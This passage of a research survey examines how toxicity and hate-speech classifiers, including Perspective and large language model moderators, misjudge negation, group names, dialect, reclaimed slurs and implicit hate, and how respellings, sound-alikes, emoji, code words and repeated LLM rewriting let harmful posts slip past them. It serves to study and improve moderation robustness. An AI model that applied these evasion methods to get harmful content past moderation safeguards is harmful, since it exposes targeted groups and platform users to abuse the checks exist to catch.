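Perspective wrongly flagged nearly every harmless sentence that negated a hateful statement. It also recognised 96 per cent of hateful sentences that negated a positive statement, such as the claim that a group's lives "do not matter". It therefore gave about the same answer whether "not" made a sentence hateful or harmless. It recognised between 68 and 89 per cent of hateful sentences with altered spelling or spacing, so in this test its error rate was higher on harmless negations than on any of those alterations.

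Swearing alone caused almost no false alarms, although it had greatly raised Perspective's toxicity scores in 2018. The two tests used different scores, and swearing may help predict ratings of toxicity but not of identity attacks. A shortcut found in one of a service's scores may therefore be missing from another.

The errors on abuse of individuals are partly a matter of definition. "You make me sick" is abusive, and a toxicity classifier should flag it, but HateCheck counts it as harmless only because it doesn't target a protected group. Llama-3 may have flagged such sentences by applying a broader definition of "hate speech" rather than by misreading them.

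Newer language models make far fewer errors on HateCheck than Perspective did in 2020. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), Wang and Song tested four models from Chinese developers that September: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was between 95 and 97 per cent. Perspective's balanced accuracy, calculated from its 2020 figures, was 69 per cent.

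Criticism that quotes hate was still sometimes wrongly flagged. MiniMax flagged 27 of the 173 such sentences, or 16 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for Perspective. Its explanations identified the hateful words as a quotation but still cited them as a problem. Of the 26 sentences that all four models got wrong, 24 were abuse of individuals or of groups outside HateCheck's definition, so the models differed from the test mostly in what they counted as hate speech.

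Part of the improvement may come from newer models having trained on HateCheck's sentences, which have been public for years. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness. The model may still mishandle negation or quotation in longer, messier comments.

### Group names as a cue

Early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) attributes such errors to imbalanced training data. Words for some groups appeared disproportionately often in comments that raters labelled toxic, so the classifier learned to treat those words as evidence of toxicity.

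Borkan and colleagues compared the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model on 77,000 simple sentences built from templates and 50 identity terms. Jigsaw had used techniques to reduce identity bias in the sixth version. It was less biased than the first, but some bias remained.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial services in 2024, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. They also found that in HateXplain, a collection of posts often used to train and test hate speech classifiers, 85 per cent of the sentences containing the neutral group words they studied were labelled "hate speech". A classifier that flagged every such sentence would be right about 85 per cent of them without considering any other words.

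The researchers replaced words for minority groups with their majority-group counterparts and compared the scores. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the versions with the replacement word. The differences were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, perhaps because hateful sentences already score close to the maximum. The researchers also examined a sample of 928 false alarms by hand. The mention of a group in an otherwise neutral sentence seemed to cause 27 per cent of those from Microsoft's service and 6 per cent of those from Perspective.

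The threshold can make this bias almost invisible or very obvious. In their replication of HateBench, Becker and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each classifier its best overall F1. With this threshold, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones. One of the harmless texts began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." The problem did not appear in the original study's results, and Becker and colleagues conclude that their choice of threshold must be responsible.

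The four models that Wang and Song tested show much less of this bias. GLM flagged 10.4 per cent of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 sentences about Black people that it wrongly flagged used reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On sentences that differed only in the group's name, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points.

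The opposite error, missing hateful statements about women, has lasted longer. In 2020, the BERT classifier correctly labelled only 35 per cent of HateCheck's template sentences about women, compared with 69 to 74 per cent of the same sentences about other groups. In 2026, Hy4 still missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often.

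Hy4 allowed "I have so much disdain for these women" as strong personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its stated reasons may not be what caused the different labels. Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the instructions. The gaps narrowed to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but these changes were small enough to be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4 began to miss more hatred of immigrants, giving that omission as its reason.

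### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Classifiers can also treat features of a dialect as signs of toxicity. They have flagged harmless greetings in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. Part of the cause is the human ratings used to train them. Raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet in this dialect offensive when researchers drew their attention to its dialect or its author's likely race. A classifier trained on ratings made without that information can learn the raters' mistakes, and a test against the same kind of ratings would count those mistakes as correct.

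It is hard to tell from the 2024 audit how much this error has shrunk. Hartmann and colleagues attributed 5 to 7 per cent of the false alarms they examined to dialect at four of the five services, and 1 per cent at Google's. These are shares of each service's false alarms, so they don't show how often a harmless comment in the dialect triggers one.

The evidence is clearer for reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves to express pride or friendship. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, with Perspective as a baseline. It compared their answers with the judgements of at least five people from the relevant community, who had decided whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or derogatory way.

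The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. For the three slurs together, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was worst for the slur reclaimed by Black communities, where nearly every system scored below zero. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of the two uses to the prompt.

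WildGuard, a system for checking requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use. Chance and Chang amended ShieldGemma's written policy to allow reclaimed language. This lowered the model's average score by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Most of the improvement in its results came from flagging less overall.

These systems had a harder task than the community members, who judged each post assuming that its author belonged to the group. WildGuard and similar systems received only the post. The same words can be friendly from one author and insulting from another, so a system without information about the author may be unable to classify them correctly. The language models in this audit are also older than those that Wang and Song tested. But reclaimed slurs accounted for most of GLM's false alarms about Black people in 2026, so the problem isn't entirely solved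 in newer models.

### Abuse without abusive words

Implicit hate expresses contempt for a group without slurs or threats, for example through a stereotype or an insinuation. It resembles the doorstop insult that the toy model overlooked. Hartmann and colleagues tested the five services on ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit statements written by a language model. Perspective missed 75 per cent of the hateful statements and flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones. On a collection of longer, more explicit comments, it missed 21 per cent of the hateful ones.

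The threshold explains part of this failure. A randomly chosen hateful statement from ToxiGen scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83 per cent of the time, so Perspective's scores contained more information than its labels did. A lower threshold would have caught more of the implicit hate but also flagged more harmless statements.

Hartmann and colleagues also examined 1,086 missed texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain by hand. They attributed 19 to 28 per cent of the misses to implicit hate, depending on the service, and at most 3 per cent to unusual spelling. When nobody is trying to evade a classifier, indirect wording apparently causes many more misses than unusual spelling.

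In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested whether newer systems recognise hatred presented as a reasonable argument. They took 4,745 hateful posts and had a language model argue for each post's hostile conclusion without stating it. One post about burning a woman's headscarf became an observation that public institutions often ban religious clothing and have rejected Muslim headscarves. A second version of each argument replaced the group's name with an indirect reference. A third turned it into a social media post with a disclaimer such as "I'm not against anyone's personal beliefs".

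The table shows the percentage of texts that each type of system flagged as hateful. The last row shows the percentage in which at least two of three trained annotators could infer a hostile view, based on a sample of 500 texts per version.

| | Original post | Argument | Indirect group name | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-type classifiers (3) | 57 | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| Safety models (3) | 70 | 35 | 38 | 18 |
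| Open language models (4) | 91 | 65 | 45 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83 | 36 | 18 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92 | 70 | 49 | 50 |
| Annotators | – | 85 | 76 | 64 |

The annotators found a hostile view in only 64 per cent of the posts with disclaimers, so a system that agreed with them perfectly would flag 64 per cent of these posts. GPT-5-mini flagged 50 per cent, 14 points fewer. The BERT-type classifiers flagged 7 per cent, so they missed nearly all the hostility that the annotators saw.

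The way Su and colleagues chose the texts also exaggerates the drop in detection from the original posts to the rewritten arguments. They kept an original post only if most of 11 classifiers flagged it, and several of those classifiers were among the systems they later tested, so the originals were easier to detect than typical hateful posts. They then used two other classifiers to remove any rewritten arguments that looked like explicit hate.

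This table contains no harmless texts, so a system that flagged everything would score 100 per cent. In a separate test, Su and colleagues added harmless arguments written by the same method. GPT-5-mini classified 73 per cent of the mixed set correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1 62 per cent, while annotators agreed with the intended labels 86 per cent of the time. GPT-5-mini scored 95 per cent on HateCheck and 81 per cent on Latent Hatred, a set of tweets containing implicit hate. The tweets did not go through SoftHateBench's rewriting process, so that process isn't the only cause of the gap between explicit and implicit hate.

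Whether a missed argument counts as an error also depends on the definition. Someone could make the point about headscarves in a debate about secular schools without hating anybody, and a polite version might also fall outside Perspective's definition of toxicity. There is much less room for disagreement about HateCheck's sentences.

To find out why models missed these texts, Su and colleagues gave three of the open language models the unstated premise along with the argument. One of them, Qwen3-4B, then flagged 92 per cent of the posts with disclaimers, up from 23 per cent. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise hate but often fail to infer it. However, a premise such as "this group harms the community" is itself openly hostile, so a classifier that relied entirely on hostile wording would also improve when given it.

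## Does training on altered text make classifiers recognise new alterations?

Developers often respond to evasion with adversarial training, which means adding altered texts to the training data with their correct labels. Testing the retrained classifier on new kinds of alteration can help show what it has learned. Someone who can read "idiiot" can also read "idoit" without being taught it, because they recognise the same word in both. If adversarial training gives a classifier this ability, it should also handle the new kinds of alteration. If the classifier has only learned more spellings, it should do well on those spellings and fail on others.

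The toy model can only store spellings. Adding "idiiot" to its vocabulary with a weight of 4 raises the score of "You are an idiiot" from 0.15 to 0.91, but "You are an idoit" still scores 0.15.

### The 2017 phrases, rescored

Perspective's later scores for the altered sentences from 2017 may be weaker evidence of real learning than they first appear. Gröndahl and colleagues resubmitted all nine sentences in 2018, and Ye and colleagues resubmitted two in 2022. The table shows five of the nine. For the column headed "joined", Gröndahl and colleagues removed the spaces and added "love".

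| Sentence before alteration | Altered, 2017 | Altered, 2018 | Altered, 2022 | Joined, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... you're an idiot" | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron" | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 0.17 | 0.82 | – | 0.35 |
| "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" | 0.11 | 0.53 | – | 0.37 |
| "They're stupid, it's getting warmer ..." | 0.02 | 0.38 | – | 0.37 |

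The nine altered sentences had an average toxicity score of 0.14 in 2017 and 0.72 in 2018. The unaltered sentences also scored somewhat higher in 2018, but their increase was far too small to explain the altered sentences' rise. Jigsaw did not document its updates, so the cause of the rise is unknown.

The scores for the joined sentences suggest that, at least in 2018, Perspective had not learned to recognise altered words in general. Eight of the nine sentences scored either 0.35 or 0.37, despite containing different insults. A word-based model would give nearly identical scores because it would process each sentence as an unknown token followed by "love", whereas a model that could recognise the joined words would probably have given more varied scores.

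Ye and colleagues also rescored two attacks from other papers. Changing one letter of a swear word had lowered a sentence's score from 0.79 to 0.07, and the altered sentence now scored 0.55. Using look-alike letters had lowered another sentence's score from 0.92 to 0.27, and it now scored 0.74. Both altered sentences would still pass on a site that used the recommended threshold of 0.8.

Developers can fix well-known phrases one by one, so Perspective's 14-point loss of accuracy on everyday respellings is a better guide to how it treated unfamiliar spellings than its results on those phrases.

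### Why digits are easy to learn and missing spaces are not

Gröndahl and colleagues ran a more controlled test on their seven rebuilt classifiers. They doubled each training set by adding an altered version of every comment, harmless or hateful, and then altered the hateful test comments in the same way. For two of the classifiers, the table shows F1 for the hateful class under attack before and after this training.

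| Alteration | Characters, logistic regression (unaltered: 0.75) | Words, LSTM (unaltered: 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.66 |
| Digits for letters | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.19 → 0.71 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.42 → 0.64 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 → 0.68 | 0.27 → 0.68 |
| Non-hateful words added | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.15 → 0.69 |

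Training on digit spellings almost fully repaired six of the seven classifiers. The program always replaced a given letter with the same digit, so each word had one altered form, and a word-based model needed only one new vocabulary entry for it. Swapping letters or inserting spaces produces more forms. A space can go in four places in "idiot", which yields eight pieces, and the training data may not include all of them. The word-based classifiers recovered most, but not all, of their performance on these alterations.

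Removing every space turns a whole comment into one vocabulary entry, so training on it helps only if the identical comment appears again. All five word-based classifiers stayed between 0 and 0.02. The character-based ones recovered completely, because the letters of "idiot" still appear in order inside "Youareanidiot" and other joined comments. For the word-based models, recovery depended on how many new forms an alteration created, as expected if training only adds spellings.

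Added words create no new spellings for the classifier to learn, so training on altered text can help in a different way. The classifier sees friendly words at the end of hateful comments as well as harmless ones, so these words stop being evidence of harmlessness. In the toy model, the weight of "love" would move from −1.5 towards 0. This training failed on the three-class classifier, whose F1 with non-hateful words added fell further, from 0.45 to 0.30. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance in its training data.

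None of these classifiers was tested on a kind of alteration missing from its additional training, so the results cannot show whether training on digits, for example, would help with swapped letters.

### Correcting the spelling first

A site can also leave its classifier alone and normalise comments before scoring them. When Gröndahl and colleagues tried an automatic spelling corrector on swapped letters, it raised the LSTM's F1 from 0.40 to 0.67, about as much as adversarial training did. For the network trained on the third Twitter set, F1 was only 0.43 with the corrector, compared with 0.61 after adversarial training. Spaces have a simpler remedy if the classifier reads characters. Deleting all spaces from both the training and test data makes their placement irrelevant, and this lowered F1 by at most 0.03.

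Ye and colleagues tested four correctors on their collection of everyday respellings. The correctors restored the right word in 58 to 76 per cent of cases. Google's search suggestions restored 70 per cent of the words with repeated letters but only 32 per cent of those with symbols or digits. The free program pyspellchecker restored 54 per cent and 81 per cent respectively. Ye and colleagues suggest that it did well because it returns its top candidate even when that candidate is improbable. In a real comment section, this might turn an unusual name or a slang word into an insult. Their test sentences were all toxic, so the test could not show how often harmless comments would be flagged by mistake.

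When Le and colleagues used correctors for accents, look-alike characters and spelling, DeepWordBug's success rate against BERT and RoBERTa fell from between 38 and 68 per cent to at most 4 per cent. But TextBugger still succeeded on 66 per cent of texts on average, and ANTHRO, which uses spellings from real comments, on 74 per cent. An attack program can try many spellings of a word and needs only one that the corrector misses. Correctors usually look for known words within a few edits of the misspelling, so a writer can often defeat them by repeating a letter a few more times.

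### Denoising with context

A corrector that considers one word at a time also cannot help when the altered word is itself a real word. "Duck" may be a bird or a swear word with one letter changed, and only the rest of the sentence shows which. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, built a model that uses this context. They damaged 70 per cent of the words in a large collection of text and trained a character-level transformer to predict the original words, a method called denoising. They then gave a toxicity classifier the transformer's internal representation of each comment rather than a corrected text.

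The researchers tested the model by scrambling the inner letters of words associated with toxicity, inserting look-alikes, or substituting similarly spelt words. They also checked whether people still found the altered comments toxic. Ten participants rated 200 comments, half of them toxic, and nobody saw both versions of the same comment. The ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. The sample was too small to rule out a modest loss of toxicity, but the check was more realistic than most because participants rated the altered comments without seeing the originals.

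On Wikipedia comments, the alterations reduced the share of toxic comments that BERT recognised from 91 to 61 per cent, and the share that the denoising model recognised from 89 to 64 per cent. After adversarial training, both recognised about 70 per cent. Denoising therefore helped only a little, even though the model had been trained on the same kinds of alteration. Kurita and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing in advance how an attacker will alter characters, though not which words the attacker will choose. The method can generalise to new words, but the experiment does not show that it generalises to new kinds of alteration.

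After adversarial training, the averaged predictions of BERT and the denoising model recognised 80 per cent of toxic comments with both altered words and added harmless phrases. BERT alone recognised 77 per cent and the denoising model 73 per cent. BERT did better on the added phrases and the denoising model on the altered letters, so averaging corrected some of each model's mistakes.

### Reading only the sound

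Le and colleagues made a classifier more strictly invariant to spelling by replacing every word with its sound code before training. The model never receives the original spelling, so it cannot distinguish two spellings with the same code. ANTHRO, which uses spellings that share a code, succeeded against this model on 2 to 15 per cent of texts, compared with 71 to 82 per cent against an ordinary BERT model.

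The protection disappeared when the attack could also use TextBugger's typos and look-alikes. The combined attack succeeded on 86 per cent of toxic comments and 92 per cent of cyberbullying texts, about as often as it did against BERT. A person can read both "stuupid" and "sutpid" as "stupid", but only "stuupid" has the same code as "stupid", because the code keeps the first two letters and "sutpid" changes the second.

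Besides missing some alterations, the sound code merges words that people easily tell apart. "Stopped" and "stupid" get the same code because both reduce to "stpd" once vowels and doubled letters are removed. A model given only the codes has to rely on the surrounding words to avoid classifying "He stopped" as an insult.

The model in *SWE2* (Mou, Ye and Lee, 2020) picks out the most important word in a message, reads its characters and its pronunciation, and uses whole words for the rest. Its accuracy was 97.5 per cent on unaltered messages and 96.7 per cent when half of the messages contained an altered word. If accuracy on the unaltered half stayed the same, the model classified about 96 per cent of the altered messages correctly. But Mou and colleagues altered only one word per message, and only by swapping characters, deleting them or replacing them with look-alikes.

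Perspective's byte-level model also has some built-in flexibility because it learns its own word pieces. Lees and colleagues showed that random letter substitutions lowered its performance, then trained it further on comments with about 30 per cent of the letters replaced. After this training, it performed as well on altered comments as it originally had on unaltered ones, with an 86.0 per cent chance of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A subword model reached 84.5 per cent after the same training, 2.1 points below its result on unaltered text. The byte-level design made the substitutions easier to learn, but the training and test comments used the same list of substitutes, so the test did not show whether the model would recognise new ones.

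### Alterations left out of training

A better test is to train a classifier on one kind of alteration and test it on others. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) did this with a BERT model that detects spam text messages. The model's additional training included only messages with inserted characters. On five other alterations from the same family, it came within 2.3 percentage points of a BERT model with full adversarial training. The gap was 4.0 points for reordered text and 19.8 points for look-alike characters. The paper calls this generalisation "class-bounded".

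The model had learned more than a list of spellings, because it handled several alterations it had never seen. But it did worst on look-alike characters, the alteration that people notice least. This result is for spam, and abuse may differ, but Le and colleagues found a similar limit with toxic comments. They trained BERT on spellings from a separate collection of news comments, which cut ANTHRO's success rate from 72 to 41 per cent. The same training cut the success rate of the combined attack with typos and look-alikes only from 82 to 72 per cent.

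Bespalov and colleagues got a much more encouraging result on tweets. They trained a BERT classifier on altered texts from five existing attack programs, then attacked it with ToxicTrap, which had not been used in the training. ToxicTrap's success rate fell from 72 to 6 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when the classifier was trained on ToxicTrap's own output.

They suggest that the unseen attack, ToxicTrap, shares patterns with the five others. That seems likely, because ToxicTrap combines synonyms with familiar character changes and the other five programs cover a wide range of alterations. The classifier may therefore have already been trained on most of the individual changes ToxicTrap makes.

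Another possible explanation is that the classifiers learned to treat odd spelling or awkward synonyms as signs of toxicity. Bespalov and colleagues altered only toxic texts, so every altered example in the training data had a toxic label. A classifier that learned this association would resist ToxicTrap even if it couldn't recognise the insults behind the altered words. The attack success rate would be low in either case, because it counts only toxic texts. To tell these explanations apart, a test would need harmless comments with the same alterations, like those that Kang and colleagues included when they compared moderation services.

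### The cost on ordinary comments

Adversarial training can also make a classifier worse on unaltered text. In the experiment by Bespalov and colleagues, training on the five attacks lowered F1 on ordinary tweets from 0.73 to 0.685. Training on ToxicTrap alone did not lower it, so the drop depends on which altered examples developers add to the training data.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) found larger losses. Training with one altered text for every three ordinary ones reduced accuracy on unaltered Jigsaw comments by 6.1 percentage points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, the collection of mostly implicit hate speech, the same method raised accuracy on altered texts by 45.3 points for BERT and 58.9 for RoBERTa.

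The paper also tests switching off two of each model's attention heads, the units a transformer uses to weigh tokens against each other. On Jigsaw comments, this protected the models at least as well as adversarial training and lowered performance on unaltered text by no more than 0.6 points. Much of the weakness to alterations therefore lay in a few components of these models, which could be disabled without new examples. On ToxiGen, switching off heads was the least effective method.

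Accuracy and F1 do not by themselves show whether a classifier flags more harmless comments or misses more toxic ones. After Kurita and colleagues trained BERT on altered words and added phrases, its F1 on unaltered Wikipedia comments fell from 0.685 to 0.653, but the share of toxic comments it recognised fell only from 91.4 to 90.4 per cent. Most of the loss in F1 must therefore come from false alarms. These figures imply that the model flagged about 15 per cent more harmless comments than before.

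### Training against human opponents

Unlike attack programs, which apply a fixed set of tricks, people can invent new ones. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired 20 trained annotators to write texts that would fool a hate speech classifier, a RoBERTa model trained on 11 existing datasets. The annotators saw how the model classified each text and adjusted their next attempts. After each round of about 10,000 texts, the researchers retrained the model and the annotators tried to fool the new version.

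The table shows the share of entries that fooled the model in each round. The last column gives each model's F1 on round 4 test texts, averaged over hateful and harmless texts. None of the models had trained on round 4 texts.

| Round | Training data | Entries that fooled the model | F1 on round 4 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing datasets | 54.7% | 60.9 |
| 2 | Plus round 1 | 34.3% | 60.9 |
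| 3 | Plus round 2 | 27.8% | 74.8 |
| 4 | Plus round 3 | 27.7% | 76.0 |

Training on the texts from round 1 made the model harder to fool in the next round but did not improve its performance on the later test. The round 2 texts raised that performance by 14 points, and the round 3 texts added only about one more. The error rate also stopped falling, though this may understate the model's progress, because the annotators got better at fooling it.

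Round 2 may have helped so much partly because the researchers changed the task. They gave annotators 22 strategies to try, including misspellings, rare insults, negation and harmless swearing. Half of the new texts were made by slightly editing another text to reverse its correct label, for example by replacing a group's name with "the local council". The model could not label both versions correctly by relying only on the words they shared.

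These pairs may also have reduced false alarms. On HateCheck, the model trained after round 1 recognised 91 per cent of hateful sentences but only 67 per cent of harmless ones, a smaller share than before that training. The final model recognised 95 per cent of the hateful sentences and 93 per cent of the harmless ones. Harmless counterparts seem to matter as much as additional examples of abuse.

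The HateCheck result is not a fully independent test, because the round 2 strategies covered many of the same weaknesses. The round 4 texts are somewhat more independent. Annotators based them on material from real hateful forums, and about half of the test texts came from people whose work was not in the training data. When Vidgen and colleagues first held out some annotators' texts in round 2, performance dropped substantially, apparently because the model had learned some of the annotators' personal habits.

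The four rounds with ordinary text barely covered emoji. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) took a model trained on those rounds and had ten annotators try to fool it with emoji over three more. They collected 5,912 texts, half of them edits that reversed the original's label. They also wrote a separate test of 3,930 sentences. In some, an emoji replaced a threatening verb, the name of a group or a letter, and in others a cheerful emoji followed a hateful statement. Existing systems, including Perspective, did poorly on this test.

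Training on the new texts greatly improved the detection of hate expressed with emoji, and the models still performed well on hate expressed in words alone. Kirk and colleagues' best model classified 87.9 per cent of the test sentences correctly. Lees and colleagues later trained their larger byte-level model on the same collection and reached 90.8 per cent. Both figures measure how well a model can learn a new alteration after people have supplied thousands of examples of it.

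## Do large language models acting as moderators fail in the same way?

Most of the systems in the last section learned to score text from thousands of rated comments, whereas an LLM moderator applies a written rule. LLM moderators are fairly robust when every text is altered in the same kind of way, but they still let through a lot of harmful text when a rewriter can see their verdicts and try again. They can also reverse a correct verdict when someone disputes it. Perspective doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't take objections as input when it scores a comment.

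### Written rules, irregular spelling and stated reasons

A trained classifier's definition of abuse is implicit in its weights, so changing the definition requires collecting new ratings and retraining. An LLM moderator's definition is a written rule, which an operator can change by editing a paragraph. The model processes the rule and the comment together and writes a verdict, such as "block" or "pass", often with a reason.

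Large language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which contains typing errors, slang and digits in place of letters. This text therefore probably includes many misspelt insults whose meaning is clear from the rest of the sentence.

The reasons a model gives for a verdict are weak evidence of what the verdict depends on. In their audit of reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang asked five models to explain their verdicts on whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory. They then added definitions of both uses to the instructions. The explanations then used words from the definitions, whichever verdict they supported. "Reclamatory", a word that appeared only in the new instructions, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why one of the slurs was derogatory. The verdicts improved for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but got worse for Llama 3 and WildChat. Different models also gave very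 similar explanations, even where their verdicts differed.

### Sound-alikes and emoji in Chinese

Much of the research on LLM moderators and altered text concerns Chinese, in which many characters share a pronunciation and writers have long used sound-alikes to get past word filters. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of large language models in *ToxiCloakCN*. They took 4,582 sentences, half offensive and half harmless, and chose harmless ones that contained swear words where they could. A program then replaced 30 per cent of each sentence with sound-alike characters or, in a second version, with emoji. They chose 30 per cent because higher rates made the sentences hard to understand.

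The table shows F1 averaged over the offensive and harmless classes. COLDetector is a BERT classifier trained on Chinese comments.

| System | Unaltered | Sound-alikes | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 0.300 | 0.003 | – |
| COLDetector | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |
| GPT-4o, instructions in Chinese | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |
| GPT-4o, instructions in English | 0.764 | 0.709 | 0.621 |

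GPT-4o's score fell more than COLDetector's when the sentences were altered, but with Chinese instructions it still scored higher on altered sentences than COLDetector did on the originals. Emoji lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.042 with Chinese instructions and by 0.143 with the same instructions in English.

The sound-alikes keep the original pronunciation, so Xiao and colleagues tried adding pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. With Chinese instructions, this raised GPT-4o's score on sound-alikes only from 0.727 to 0.741 and lowered its score on unaltered sentences from 0.796 to 0.763.

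Some of GPT-4o's correct verdicts came with wrong explanations. It flagged one sentence partly because it took a sound-alike phrase to mean domestic violence, while the human annotators understood the writer to be saying that he had reported a woman and insulted her. A count of correct verdicts would include this sentence despite the misreading. Only two annotators explained what the sentences meant, and they did so for only a few, so the study does not show how many of the altered sentences people could read.

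Unusual spelling is not a reliable sign of abuse either, so a moderator that blocked every sound-alike would also block harmless posts. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), a later study of sound-alikes in Chinese, includes harmless examples, such as a joke that literally reads "I'm not Miss Li" but sounds like "I don't understand".

### Small average losses, many changed verdicts

SinoGlyphBench tested models newer than GPT-4o and altered the shapes of Chinese characters instead of their sounds. The 6.1-point rise in missed harmful texts was an average over light and heavy alterations. When Wang and colleagues altered both the words that decided the label and the words around them, the rise was 12.5 points.

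Individual verdicts changed more than these averages suggest. The models lost 24.3 per cent of their correct verdicts when the texts were altered, but their overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, so many other verdicts must have changed from wrong to right. On a smaller, balanced part of the test, the models were right about 65 per cent of the time before any alteration. If that was also true of the whole test, they lost about 16 points of accuracy on some texts and gained about 11 on others.

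Many of the texts were probably borderline. The models had to choose among four labels, and the human annotators often disagreed at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.33. A small disturbance can easily change the verdict on a borderline text in either direction.

Warning the models that a text might contain deliberately altered characters helped only slightly. When the alteration split characters into their components, the share of correct verdicts that survived rose from 83.6 to 84.6 per cent. When it used similar shapes from other scripts, the share rose from 76.2 to 77.6 per cent. Showing the text as a picture had mixed effects. The share was 80.7 per cent for shapes from other scripts, which a picture preserves, but 78.1 per cent for split characters. (Only ten of the twelve models could take pictures, so the comparison is approximate.)

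### Respelling and code words in English

OpenAI's newer moderation service still let through most of the altered English texts in Becker and colleagues' replication of HateBench, but that study did not test general models given a written rule. The closest English test of such models concerns false claims about COVID-19 rather than abuse. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) wrote 20 sentences containing such claims and altered one to five important words in each, using seven kinds of alteration. They asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, whether each version contained misinformation.

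The type of alteration mattered more than the choice of model. Respelling the words had little effect. With five words respelt, six of the seven models were still estimated to flag more than half of the sentences. Code words worked much better, and replacing about two to four words, depending on the model, was enough for half of the sentences to pass.

Fillies and colleagues did not ask people to read the sentences. When asked to restore the original words, GPT-4o-mini succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time after one word had been replaced with a code word. Readers who don't know the code might do no better, so a model that passes such a sentence may not be making an error. The result for respelling is easier to interpret because the models mostly gave the right verdict. It suggests that simple misspellings, which defeated Perspective in 2017, are not much of an obstacle for large language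 models, though a test on insults could give a different result.

### Twelve rounds of rewriting

The tests so far alter a text once and record the verdict. But a commenter whose post is blocked can rewrite it and try again, and has many chances to get it past a model whose verdicts change easily. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) imitated this repeated rewriting with 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. All the posts showed signs of deliberate disguise and had escaped the platform's moderation until users reported them. They fall almost equally into five categories: abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that tries to draw people away from the platform.

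Professional moderators recorded what each post really meant. The researchers then sorted the posts into 229 groups of 5 to 25 with similar meanings and disguises. For each group, they ran the following procedure:

1. A language model rewrites every post in the group, using one shared approach.
2. The moderator under test blocks or passes each new version and gives a short reason.
3. A comparison model sees the original and the new version together and rates, from 1 to 5, how well the harmful meaning has survived.
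4. Another model examines the verdicts, reasons and ratings, and proposes a revised approach. The program keeps the revision only if it improves the group's overall score.

The procedure runs for twelve rounds. A rewritten post counts as a success if the moderator passes it and the comparison model rates it at least 3, so a version that passes only because it has become harmless should not count.

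Jian and colleagues tested thirteen moderators: seven leading models, and three small open models in two versions each. The table gives the percentage of harmful posts that the leading models missed. For rewritten posts, it counts only those that kept their meaning according to the comparison model.

| Moderator | All posts, as found | All posts, rewritten | Abuse, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 73.1 | 46.8 |
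| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 73.2 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 73.0 | 48.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5 | 82.8 | 62.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6 | 85.4 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 86.2 | 71.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3 | 88.8 | 78.6 |
| Average | 38.4 | 80.3 | 62.5 |

Rewriting more than doubled the average miss rate, and most of the increase came in the first few rounds. It also worked on posts that the moderators had found easy. In one group of gambling promotions, the seven models caught every post in their original form but missed an average of 86 per cent after rewriting. The small models missed more, 91.2 per cent on average.

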